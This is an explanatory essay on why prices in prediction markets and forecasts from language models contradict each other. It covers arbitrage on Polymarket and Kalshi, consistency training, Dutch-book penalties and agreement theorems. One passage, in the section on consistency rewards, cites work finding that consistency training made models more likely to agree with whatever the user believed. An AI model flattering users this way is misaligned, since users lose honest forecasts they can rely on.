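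Even the seven cases may be errors in the data. Polymarket also displays an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, so the YES and NO lists of offers should always match. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, compared the lists for a week in May 2026. They found 20 isolated mismatches among more than 308 million messages from the platform, which they attribute to faults in the data feed.

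Contradictions between separate markets on the same game were more common. A bet that a team wins by at least two points should never cost more than a bet that it wins, because the first outcome implies the second. But Polymarket trades the two bets separately and does not automatically link their prices. If the first bet costs too much, a trader can buy "the team wins" and "the team does not win by two or more". At 60 and 38 cents, for example, the pair costs 98 cents and pays at least 1 dollar.

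Cheng and colleagues found 290 such cases, nearly all during play and mostly in the last minutes, when one basket can change the odds sharply. The median case lasted 16 seconds and offered a profit of about 1%. In 77% of the cases, a trader could not have spent even 100 dollars because too few claims were on offer. A trader who put up to 100 dollars into every case would have earned about 560 dollars in a month.

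Gaps also tend to be wider where few people trade. Tsang and Yang followed Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election for ten months and found that the sum of the YES and NO prices moved closer to $1 as trading grew. The gap in Kamala Harris's market widened temporarily in late July, when she replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate and orders rushed into a market that had seen little trading.

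### How much did traders earn?

Arbitrage profits are another measure of how often prices contradict each other. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) examined Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025 and estimated that traders earned nearly $40 million from arbitrage. About $10.6 million came from the YES and NO prices of single questions, and about $29 million from questions with several possible outcomes, such as which candidate would win. Separate markets that were logically linked contributed only about $95,000.

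The larger totals probably include a lot of profit that was not strictly arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases as part of one arbitrage if the same trader made them within about an hour. Suppose a trader buys YES at 40 cents, its price rises, and the trader then buys NO at 45 cents. The pair cost 85 cents and pays out 1 dollar, so this method records a gain of 15 cents. But the two prices may have added up to 1 dollar at every moment, in which case the trader profited by taking a risk between the purchases and getting lucky.

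Gebele and colleagues used much stricter criteria. They left out single questions and counted only trades that formed a recognizable arbitrage, with all purchases made within seconds or minutes of each other. Their total for the same twelve months was about $291,000, roughly a hundredth of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues found for questions with several outcomes.

The low profits from linked markets have at least two possible causes. One is that the links are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of election markets. The model and an automatic check flagged 374 pairs, but only 13 passed manual review. The other is that traders had little to gain. Prices in these pairs contradicted each other mainly when trading was thin, and the maximum profit from one opportunity averaged about $100.

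### A conversion that works in one direction

Questions with several outcomes allow a useful comparison, because Polymarket makes some contradictions easier to cash in than others. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. A trader who holds NO on A and NO on B will receive the same amount as someone who holds 1 dollar and YES on C, whoever wins:

| Winner | NO on A | NO on B | Both NO claims together | 1 dollar plus YES on C |
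|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The same holds for any number of outcomes. Write $Y_i$ and $N_i$ for the payoffs of the YES and NO claims on outcome $i$, and let $S$ be any group of $k$ outcomes. Since $N_i=1-Y_i$ and exactly one YES claim pays 1 dollar,

$$\sum_{i\in S}N_i=(k-1)+\sum_{j\notin S}Y_j.$$

Polymarket lets traders exchange the left side for the right side at any time, but not the right for the left.

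To see why the direction matters, suppose YES costs 50 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 23 cents for C, a total of $1.03. NO then costs 50 cents for A and 70 cents for B. A trader can buy both NO claims for $1.20, convert them into $1 and a YES on C, and sell that YES for 23 cents. The trader has made 3 cents and can now use the money for another trade.

Now suppose that YES on C costs 17 cents, so the three prices add up to 97 cents. The trader can buy all three YES claims and is certain to receive 1 dollar, but has to wait for the official result because Polymarket won't convert them. Traders can therefore take their profit immediately when the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but not when they add up to less.

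Gebele and colleagues recorded offers on such questions during sampled hours in April and May 2026. After fees, they found 36 contradictions in the direction that traders can convert and 2,098 in the other. Of the 624 cases in their analysis of durations, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes, nearly the whole hour of observation. For contradictions they saw both begin and end, the median duration was 8 seconds in the convertible direction and 16 seconds in the other. The 8-second median comes from only five cases, so the evidence on speed is much weaker than the evidence on frequency.

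The profits also suggest that conversion matters. Gebele and colleagues estimate that, on questions Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, traders made $1.086 million by converting claims and about $32,000 by collecting complete sets to hold until the result. The $1.086 million is partly an estimate because only about $206,000 of it came from turning complete sets of NO claims directly into cash, and the rest depends partly on the value of the YES claims that traders received in return. Competition seems to have increased, since the median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026.

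Some other difference between the two directions could have caused the imbalance. An older version of Polymarket, which had no conversion, provides a rough check. Gebele and colleagues found similar numbers of contradictions in both directions there, and about 40% lasted longer than 50 minutes. This supports their explanation, although the older version also set prices differently and had less trading.

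### The same event on two platforms

Traders can't convert a claim on one platform into a claim on another, so someone who buys YES on one and NO on the other usually has to hold both until the outcome. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used language models, with human checks, to look for matches among more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. About 6% had an equivalent or logically related event on another platform. Even in the most heavily traded of these markets, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from consistency after accounting for trading costs.

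For many pairs of equivalent markets, these gaps offered a guaranteed profit nearly the whole time both markets were open, usually because one platform consistently had the higher price. For another group of pairs, fees were larger than the gap, so a guaranteed profit was almost never available.

In the most prominent case, the 2024 presidential election, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, an exchange that mainly serves US residents, differed before election night by about 3 cents on average and sometimes by as much as 7. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that the weekly gap in October and November was always above the roughly 2 percentage points a trader needed to break even. It also cites a study by Ng and colleagues in which Polymarket's prices predicted Kalshi's later prices, but not the reverse. Kalshi's traders were apparently slow to use already public information.

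More trading did not eliminate contradictory probabilities. *Prediction Markets?*, a study of several exchanges during the last weeks of the campaign, found that arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks. Tsang and Yang, by contrast, found that gaps between YES and NO on Polymarket narrowed as trading grew. Additional traders seem to help most where they can profit from a contradiction immediately.

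Differences in opinion may well have caused the election gap, but the difficulty of trading across platforms better explains why it lasted. Gebele and Matthes argue that different beliefs cannot explain the gap, since everyone had access to the same news. This is too strong, because people can read the same news and disagree, and the two platforms had partly separate customers.

### Different questions with similar wording

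Some apparent contradictions arise because two platforms' questions are different. For example, Kalshi and Polymarket both offer bets on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Probabilities of 60% on one platform and 40% on the other could therefore both be correct. Gebele and Matthes report that their matching system and their human annotator both mistook the two questions for the same one.

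The election markets had a similar problem. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump paid out if major news organizations declared him the winner, while Kalshi's paid out if he was inaugurated. A declared winner might die or otherwise fail to take office, so a slightly higher price on Polymarket would have been coherent.

Two platforms may settle what seems to be the same bet differently. Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced and mouthed the words, but it was unclear whether she sang. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi declared no winner and paid 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. Polymarket decided that she had performed and paid YES in full, according to Mondaq's *It's Not on the House*.

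A trader with YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket therefore received 26 cents for a pair that should have paid 1 dollar. The opposite pair paid 1.74 dollars, but nobody could have relied on that. Traders who fear such a ruling may reasonably choose not to trade on a gap of a few cents.

### The price of waiting

A guaranteed profit can be a poor investment if it takes too long to arrive. Suppose that YES on one platform and NO on another cost 97 cents together and are certain to pay 1 dollar. The return is $1/0.97-1$, or about 3.1%. If the money arrives in a month, a trader who could repeat the trade every month would earn about 44% a year. If it takes a year, 3.1% is less than the 4% that Polymarket has paid on some long-term positions. For a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the pair is the better investment only if it pays out within about nine months. If the payout is further away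 than that, the contradiction can remain even after everyone has noticed it.

Waiting affects individual prices too. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), Gebele and Matthes describe the price of a claim as

$$P=p\,D(\tau),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the event, $\tau$ is the time until the claim pays, and $D(\tau)$ is what traders will pay now for a certain dollar after that time. On Polymarket's question of whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, NO cost around 96 cents for months. Someone who reads prices as probabilities would conclude that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming. More plausibly, they wanted a return of 4.2% for locking up their money for most of a year. YES would have cost about 4 cents, so the two prices were coherent but still a poor guide to the probability.

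To estimate $D$, Gebele and Matthes looked at claims that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week without a later reversal. They assumed that traders regarded the highest-priced claims at each distance from settlement as practically certain. Uncorrected prices understated the chance of likely events, and this understatement grew with the time until settlement. Correcting for the discount reduced this trend by 48% to 88%, depending on which of the high prices they used. The true effect of waiting may be smaller, because even very high prices can reflect some real doubt about the outcome.

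The cost of waiting may also explain the imbalance in Polymarket's questions with several outcomes. A complete set of YES claims pays 1 dollar only at settlement, so it is worth a little less than 1 dollar before then. Traders have no reason to correct the total until the shortfall exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Kalshi pays interest on the money traders have tied up, and nearly certain claims there cost closer to 1 dollar than on Polymarket. But the two platforms differ in many other ways, so interest may not fully explain the price difference.

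### Forecasts without money at stake

On the website Metaculus, people make forecasts without betting money, so nobody can profit by correcting a contradiction. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gives a possible example. The site's forecast was April 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI system and January 2031, about 57 months later, for a more demanding kind of general AI. But on a separate question about the time between the two events, the forecast was about 26 months.

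One commenter suggests that the site had too few forecasters with too little motivation to fix such errors. Others point out that different people may have answered each question, or that some had forgotten to update their answers. The original poster was also unsure whether the questions defined the weaker system in the same way.

The numbers may not be contradictory, because they are medians, and the gap between two medians need not equal the median gap, even when each person's forecasts are consistent. Suppose three people expect the weaker system in 1, 2 and 10 years and the stronger one in 3, 7 and 12 years. The medians are 2 and 7 years, which are five years apart. But the three people expect gaps of 2, 5 and 2 years, so the median gap is only two years.

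Contradictions plausibly last longer when nobody can profit from them, but this one example is not enough to establish that. Gebele and Matthes's comparison of platforms does not help, because they excluded sites that don't use real money.

### Friction or ignorance?

How fast these markets correct a contradiction depends more on how easily traders can collect a profit than on how much they know about the event. A program that closes a gap between YES and NO prices in a few seconds needs only arithmetic and no opinion about who will win the game. But the election gap lasted for weeks even though thousands of well-informed people were watching both prices.

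If two platforms keep pricing exactly the same event differently, at least one price is wrong as a probability, though the error may be small. When the prices are 60 and 63 cents, at least one is off by 1.5 percentage points or more. Fees, the wait for payout and the risk that the platforms rule differently on the outcome could account for the whole gap, in which case it is almost no evidence of what traders know.

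Ignorance is a better explanation when a gap would still be worth closing after all those costs. In their cross-platform study, Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who, starting in 2022, always bought the equivalent pair with the highest annual return and held it until the outcome. After fees and other trading costs, the trader's money grew about thirteenfold in 800 days, over 15 trades. The cost of waiting cannot explain returns that high, so other traders may have overlooked these pairs. They may also have known about them and stayed away because they could invest only small amounts or did not trust the two platforms to rule the same way.

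## What could correct contradictory AI forecasts, and when should it fail?

A trader who profits from contradictory prices also corrects them, because each trade moves a price. Nothing similar happens when a language model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Even if a bettor found someone willing to trade at the model's odds, winning the bets wouldn't change the model. Its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training that change only when somebody trains it again.

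Related questions also tend to reach a model in separate sessions. For example, one user might ask whether a bill will pass and another whether it will fail. When the model answers the second user, it has no record of its answer to the first.

Pressure to correct contradictory forecasts therefore has to come from something other than trading. It could come from rewards for accuracy, training for consistency, systems that review related forecasts, or users. There are published experiments on consistency training and review systems, but the claims below about users and the comparison with market frictions are inferences from the theory.

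### Rewards for accuracy on single questions

Developers mostly train language models on one answer at a time. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard methods, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts or to give answers that earn a high reward. Neither method compares the model's answers to related questions with one another.

Accuracy rewards still push forecasts towards coherence indirectly. True probabilities are coherent, so forecasts that all matched them would be too. But the push becomes very weak as the contradiction between forecasts gets smaller.

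Suppose a model gives 52% to an event and 52% to its opposite. Its average Brier score on the two questions is 0.2504 whether or not the event happens. At 50% and 50% the score would be 0.2500, an improvement of only 0.0004. More generally, let $a$ and $c$ be the two forecasts, and suppose they add up to $1+2d$. Lowering each of them by $d$ makes them coherent, and if the event happens the score improves by

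$$\frac{(1-a)^2+c^2}{2}-\frac{(1-a+d)^2+(c-d)^2}{2}=d^2.$$

The improvement is the same whether or not the event happens. As the gap narrows, a bettor's guaranteed profit on the linear program, which is $d$, shrinks in proportion to the gap, while the accuracy reward shrinks with its square.

The last column of this table shows how many independent questions are needed to detect the improvement, defined as the number at which the expected improvement is twice its standard error. It assumes the events are truly 50% likely.

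| Forecasts for the event and its opposite | Arbitrage profit | Brier improvement | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 400 |
| 55% and 55% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 52% and 52% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 10,000 |
| 51% and 51% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 40,000 |

A model also has limited capacity to improve, and correcting larger errors raises its accuracy more than correcting small contradictions. If certain events happen 70% of the time, raising the forecast for them from 50% to 60% improves the expected Brier score by 0.03. That is 75 times the gain from correcting forecasts of 52% for both an event and its opposite. Training on accuracy should therefore remove large contradictions and leave many small ones.

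The earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, can build contradictions in. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this with an example of two writers who contribute equally to the training texts but tend to use different styles. The first always asserts a claim, and the second always denies it. Suppose that the first wrote 60% of the formal texts and the second wrote 60% of the casual ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% after a formal prompt and 40% after a casual one. More data would not remove the contradiction, because the model already predicts the texts correctly.

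One could object that the model is right to use the style, since it is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy replies that the style in which users ask a question is not evidence about whether the claim is true. This is a good reply for a model used as a forecaster. But the proof covers only text prediction, and later training on correct answers could stop the style from affecting the model's answers.

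### What happened after training on outcomes

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, learned from about 52,000 questions based on news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended on whether each answer was right and how well its stated probability fitted the outcome. It never compared two answers. Contradictions nevertheless became smaller on average in Paleka and colleagues' checks. These are the average scores on the logarithmic measure:

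| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Implication | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Conditional probability | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives an overall improvement of 44%, which conflicts with these detailed results. The improvement on the frequentist metric was only 4%.

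Negation is the simplest check, and the model did worse on it after training. Its average score became roughly what a forecaster would get for giving 62% to both an event and its opposite. The comparison covers a single model before and after training, so some of the changes may be chance. Dragonevskiy's experiments give another reason not to expect accuracy training to fix negation. Further training on the truth of individual facts raised a small model's typical negation error from 0.24 to 0.33 in one experiment and to 0.28 in another, though the second increase was small compared with the variation between runs.

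These results fit the theory reasonably well. Rewarding accuracy reduced overall incoherence without targeting it, but did not guarantee improvement on any particular relation.

### Rewards for consistency

A developer can also reward consistency directly. Pres and colleagues propose scoring a model's answers to a set of related questions together, and adding that score to the ordinary training objective:

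$$\text{reward for each answer}+\lambda\times\text{reward for consistency between answers},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency matters. Andrews suggests using the largest Dutch-book profit as a penalty. This would put much more pressure on small contradictions. Moving from 52% and 52% to 50% and 50% lowers the penalty by 0.02, which is 50 times the Brier improvement.

A model trained to be consistent may learn to do so trivially, such as by answering 50% to nearly everything. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the ordinary rewards, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with whatever the user believed.

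Dragonevskiy tested a betting penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using factual claims instead of forecasts. During training, a program found the best bets against the model's answers, and the training penalty was proportional to the program's profit. This is the closest AI equivalent of a market, because the bettor's profit changes the forecaster. In four runs, the typical negation error fell to 0.003, compared with 0.33 for models trained only on the facts. But in half of the runs, the answers stopped tracking the truth. Some settled near 50%, while others were extreme and consistent with each other but not with the facts.

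Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known and repeated the experiment with ten runs:

| | Trained only on the facts | With the Brier and betting penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Typical negation error | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average gap between question formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83% | 85% |

The Brier penalty alone more than halved the negation error, but narrowing the gap between question formats required the betting penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The method was less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where factual accuracy fell to about chance in one of four runs.

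These experiments show that training can remove simple contradictions from small models with little loss of accuracy, as long as some of the claims have known answers. It is less clear whether this works for forecasts, because the outcomes of recent questions are unknown and those of old questions may already be in the training data.

Training for one type of consistency may also not improve others. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session. Its probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Further training reduced this drift without lowering accuracy, but the method only compares repeated answers to one question, so it does not test whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

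### Systems that review related forecasts

A developer can correct a model's forecasts after it makes them, without changing the model. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts related forecasts towards consistency. It worked best on the negation check and worst on the expected evidence check, and did not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks it didn't target.

Asking related questions together may be a simpler correction. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 14 events that described the next day's return on a stock. The average arbitrage profit was about 0.002 when each question had its own session. When they put all 14 in a single query, the profit fell nearly to zero, about what rounding errors would produce. Asking about each event alongside its opposite also helped, but pairing events without a close logical link made the answers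 less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar do not expect ordinary users to ask related questions together.

A reviewing system also has to identify which questions are logically related. A set of 1,000 questions contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most have no useful logical connection, and language models often report connections that don't exist, as Saguillo and colleagues found with election markets.

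Even after the system has found the links, checking them all at once can take a lot of computation. The linear program has to cover every possible combination of outcomes, and 30 independent yes-or-no events have more than a billion. In practice, a reviewing system will probably check only the most common or most important relations.

### Users

Users probably exert the weakest pressure on AI forecasts to be consistent. Most people see one answer and never ask the related question that would reveal a contradiction. If they do notice one, they can ignore the forecast or work out their own, but the next user still gets the same contradictory answers.

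Unlike a trader, a user usually earns nothing for finding a contradiction. Complaints or lost customers could persuade the developer to act, but only if users can tell a coherent forecaster from an incoherent one. Users with a lot at stake are more likely to check. For example, a firm that trades on a model's forecasts would lose money if it bought claims on both sides of a question for more than their total payout, so it has a reason to compare forecasts before trading.

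### Market frictions and their AI counterparts

The costs that keep contradictory prices apart have rough counterparts for AI forecasts. These matches are analogies rather than experimental findings.

| Market friction | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost: traders have to find linked claims | Someone has to find related questions among those that separate users asked | A trader profits from finding a contradiction, but a user usually doesn't |
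| Lock-up and long horizons: the profit arrives only when the event is settled | Outcomes arrive too late to train the model | Consistency checks need no outcomes, so a developer doesn't have to wait for them |
| Limited capital: traders can't afford to close every gap | Limited computing power: nobody can ask and compare every related question | A failed correction doesn't reduce the computing power available for the next one |
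| Unmatched wording: contracts on two platforms differ slightly | A reviewing system doesn't recognize that two questions mean the same thing, or wrongly matches two that differ | A developer can reword questions at little cost, but traders can't rewrite a contract |

One company usually controls a model, which is the biggest difference from a market. The company can test thousands of related questions, retrain the model and correct every copy at once, without waiting for other traders or posting collateral. If a simple contradiction persists across successive versions, the most likely explanation is that the company hasn't made fixing it a priority. This reasoning doesn't apply to contradictions between models from different companies, since nobody controls both.

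Large contradictions should also be easier to correct than large mispricings are in Shleifer and Vishny's model, because an AI developer doesn't lose money as the gap grows, and the accuracy reward for closing it grows with the square of its size.

Contradictions in AI forecasts could last longer than those in market prices. When an event's outcome is known, any contradiction between the prices of claims on it ends. But a model that tends to overstate the probability of both an event and its opposite will make the same mistake on the next question until someone retrains it or adds a system to review its forecasts.

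### Can a reasoner with limited time be coherent?

Some incoherence may be unavoidable for any reasoner with limited time, because full coherence requires certainty about everything that follows from logic and mathematics. For example, mathematics determines whether a distant digit of π is 7, so a fully coherent forecaster would give that a probability of 0% or 100%. Someone without time to calculate the digit would sensibly say 10%.

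Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, sets a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices that change over time. Andrews summarizes the requirement this way: no computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profits. Dragonevskiy adds that the theory considers only traders with limited computing time.

Suppose a reasoner assigns 60% probability to a statement and 60% to its negation. A trader who exploits this once makes 20 cents on $1 bets, which the standard allows. But if the reasoner makes the same mistake on every new statement, a simple program can keep collecting 20 cents forever. To meet the standard, the reasoner must eventually stop making this mistake, but it can keep making mistakes that no trader could find quickly enough to exploit without limit.

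Logical induction therefore predicts which contradictions should disappear first, but it justifies fewer of them than it might seem to. Anyone can detect the contradiction between 60% and 60% by adding the two numbers, so lack of computing time doesn't explain why it persists. The standard restricts only what traders can earn in the long run, so it sets no deadline for correcting a contradiction, and a finite test can't show that a reasoner has violated it. A language model with fixed weights also doesn't adjust its probabilities when someone finds a way to exploit them, so there is no reason to expect it to meet the standard. Andrews also notes that the theory concerns logical statements, not the events that forecasters usually consider.

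Dragonevskiy gives a version for finite sets of claims, in which each trader can combine only a few claims at a time. Checking all groups of two or three claims is manageable, but checking the whole set for coherence is NP-complete, which means it probably has no fast general solution. Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited resources can be coherent only up to some level of complexity.

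This conclusion is too strong, because producing coherent forecasts can be easier than checking someone else's. Suppose a forecaster simulates 1,000 possible futures and answers every question by counting how many of them contain the event. If the event happens in 600 futures, it doesn't happen in the other 400, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. The other rules of probability hold too, as long as every answer comes from the same 1,000 futures. The forecasts may be inaccurate, but they are coherent without anyone checking them. A language model, however, has no such fixed list of futures to consult in every session.

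### Are language models incoherent by construction?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the way language models produce answers makes incoherence inevitable. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, then either writes the most likely word or picks one at random according to those probabilities. When a user asks for a forecast, the model writes the number most likely to follow the question, which isn't always the number that best reflects its uncertainty about the event.

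Goldstein's example has two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is right. Each set is coherent:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of probabilities | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set of probabilities | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third set of probabilities | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
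| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The likeliest answer for A alone is 30%, and for B alone it is 40%, each with a weight of 40%. But two of the sets give 30% for "A or B", and their combined weight is 60%. The model therefore outputs 30%, 40% and 30%, although the first two numbers add up to 70%. If it trades claims that pay 100 dollars at these prices, it buys the claims on A and B for 70 dollars and sells the claim on "A or B" for 30 dollars. The payouts cancel out, so it loses 40 dollars whatever happens.

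A person with the same uncertainty could report the weighted averages, which are coherent because 21% and 25% add up to 46%. Picking answers at random can still produce incoherent forecasts, because the model may use different sets of probabilities for different questions.

One of the replies Goldstein considers is that a model can stay consistent if it answers all the questions in one conversation and can see its earlier answers. Goldstein accepts this, so the argument is about separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar's near-zero result for 14 events in one query also supports the reply.

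Another reply is that the model may have coherent probabilities internally, even if its answers are incoherent. Goldstein answers that beliefs are supposed to guide coherent action, and these internal probabilities don't. That objection matters for whether the model has beliefs, but less for someone who only wants a forecast. In the example, a program could read the probabilities of all the possible answers and use them to report the average answer. The result would be coherent even though the model's own answers weren't.

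The model could also be nearly certain which number to write. Goldstein doubts this, because training on varied text rewards models for spreading their probability over several possible next words. The incoherence in the example can arise only if no single set of probabilities has a weight above 50%. A model that reasons at length before answering might combine its hypotheses first and then write the average with near certainty.

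Some evidence suggests that this condition often fails. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times with random sampling, and it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. A model that gave its likeliest answer only 40% of the time would rarely do that. Its answers were still incoherent, so most of that incoherence probably has some other cause. Goldstein shows how a language model can be incoherent even when its underlying probabilities are reasonable, but not that every language model must be.

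### Where incoherence should last longest

The theory makes several predictions that researchers could test.

Contradictions should last longer between sessions than within one, and longer when users ask about an event in different words, formats or languages than when one question plainly negates another. Dragonevskiy found some evidence of differences between formats. Before any further training, four small models gave inconsistent answers across two question formats. Betting on those gaps would have guaranteed average profits of 0.02 to 0.15, even where the models' answers within one format were nearly coherent.

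Complicated relations should cause more lasting incoherence than simple ones. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events and found that sets with more logical links between events had higher arbitrage profits, by about 0.001 when the events involved two stocks and 0.002 when they involved two days. But forecasts became less consistent on negation, a simple relation, after outcome training, so the type of relation may matter as much as its complexity.

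Forecasts about the distant future should be less coherent, because developers can't yet train on the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008 for stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, compared with 0.002 for the next day. But they also worded the long-range questions differently, which could explain the gap. A better test would change only the date. If missing outcomes are the cause, incoherence should rise at the point where training questions run out and then level off.

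Training on accuracy should shrink large contradictions to a few percentage points, then reduce them little further. Training with a Dutch-book penalty should keep reducing them. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with each method, and running the same consistency checks on both at regular intervals during training.

Finally, if a model has fixed weights and no system reviewing its forecasts, its average incoherence on a fixed set of questions should stay about the same for months and change only when the developer releases a new version. In a market, by contrast, a gap between inconsistent prices can narrow whenever a trader notices it. If the model's incoherence fell steadily without any change to the model, its instructions or the information it can look up, this theory would be missing some form of correction.

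## When should different AI systems agree about the same event?

Suppose system A gives an event 40% and system B gives it 60%. As the first section showed, a trader who bets with both gains 20 cents per 1-dollar claim whatever happens. Yet each system may be coherent and reasonable given what it has read. Whether they should agree depends on why their forecasts differ.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

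Under some conditions, rational forecasters cannot knowingly disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same probabilities before seeing any evidence (priors), and their probabilities for an event after seeing evidence (posteriors) are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on.

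One of Aumann's examples uses a coin that might be weighted. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, start out thinking every possible weighting is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Both answers are correct given what each has seen. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

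The proof is short. Let $P$ be the set of situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. Ann's private information divides $P$ into parts $P_1,P_2,\dots$, and her forecast must be the same number $q_A$ in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. For an event $E$ and a shared prior $p$, this means that $p(E\cap P_j)=q_A\,p(P_j)$ for each part. Adding up the parts gives

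$$p(E\cap P)=q_A\,p(P).$$

The same argument for Ben gives $p(E\cap P)=q_B\,p(P)$, so $q_A=q_B$.

Ann and Ben can know each other's forecasts and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is among the first two or the last two. Ben learns only whether it is state 4. In state 1, Ann's forecast is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's forecast, but they still differ because Ben can't rule out state 3, where Ann would not know his forecast. If they announce their forecasts in turn, they reach agreement. Ben's 1/3 publicly rules out state 4. Ann then repeats 1/2, which rules out state 3 because her forecast there would now be zero, and Ben moves to 1/2.

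A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Ann would still say 2/3 if she had tossed the coin four times and got three heads, and Ben would still say 1/3 after one head and three tails. If Ann's forecast came from one toss and Ben's from four, the right joint forecast is 3/7, or about 43%, whereas averaging their forecasts would give 50%.

### Why refuse a bet that looks good?

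Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. Their no-trade theorem has four main assumptions:

- No trader enjoys risk for its own sake.
- Before receiving private information, the traders have already made every deal that would benefit them all.
- They agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event happened and if it didn't. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant.
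- When they consider a new trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone is willing to accept it.

New private information then cannot produce a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading. If everyone dislikes risk, they don't trade at all. Unlike Aumann's theorem, this one allows traders to start with different probabilities for the event, as long as they agree on what the evidence means.

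An example from the paper shows why. There are five possible signals, and these are their joint probabilities with the event:

| Signal | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can't tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Ben can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the signal is 3, Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a 67% probability. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3 and gives it 33%. If Ann bet Ben 1 dollar at even odds that the event would happen, both would expect to win.

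But each should ask when the other would accept. Ben would recognize signal 1 and refuse, because the event is then 80% likely. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the signal must be 2, which makes the event only 25% likely, and Ann should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". The bet can then go ahead only at signal 3, where the event is 50% likely and neither has an advantage, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will refuse.

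Real markets have plenty of trade, so Milgrom and Stokey's assumptions must often fail. In a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), they asked why traders would gather information that they can't profit from. One answer is that informed traders can profit from the mistakes of noise traders.

### Which assumptions fail for AI systems?

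Two AI systems that answer separately never see each other's forecasts, so neither theorem requires them to agree. If they did exchange forecasts and evidence, the result should depend on what caused the disagreement:

| Why the systems differ | What the agreement theorem assumes | Should sharing evidence close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| They found different search results | Each forecast is common knowledge | Yes, once both have read everything |
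| Their training data ends on different dates | Each forecast is common knowledge | Yes, if the older system gets the missing news |
| They learned from different data or by different methods | The priors are the same | Not necessarily |
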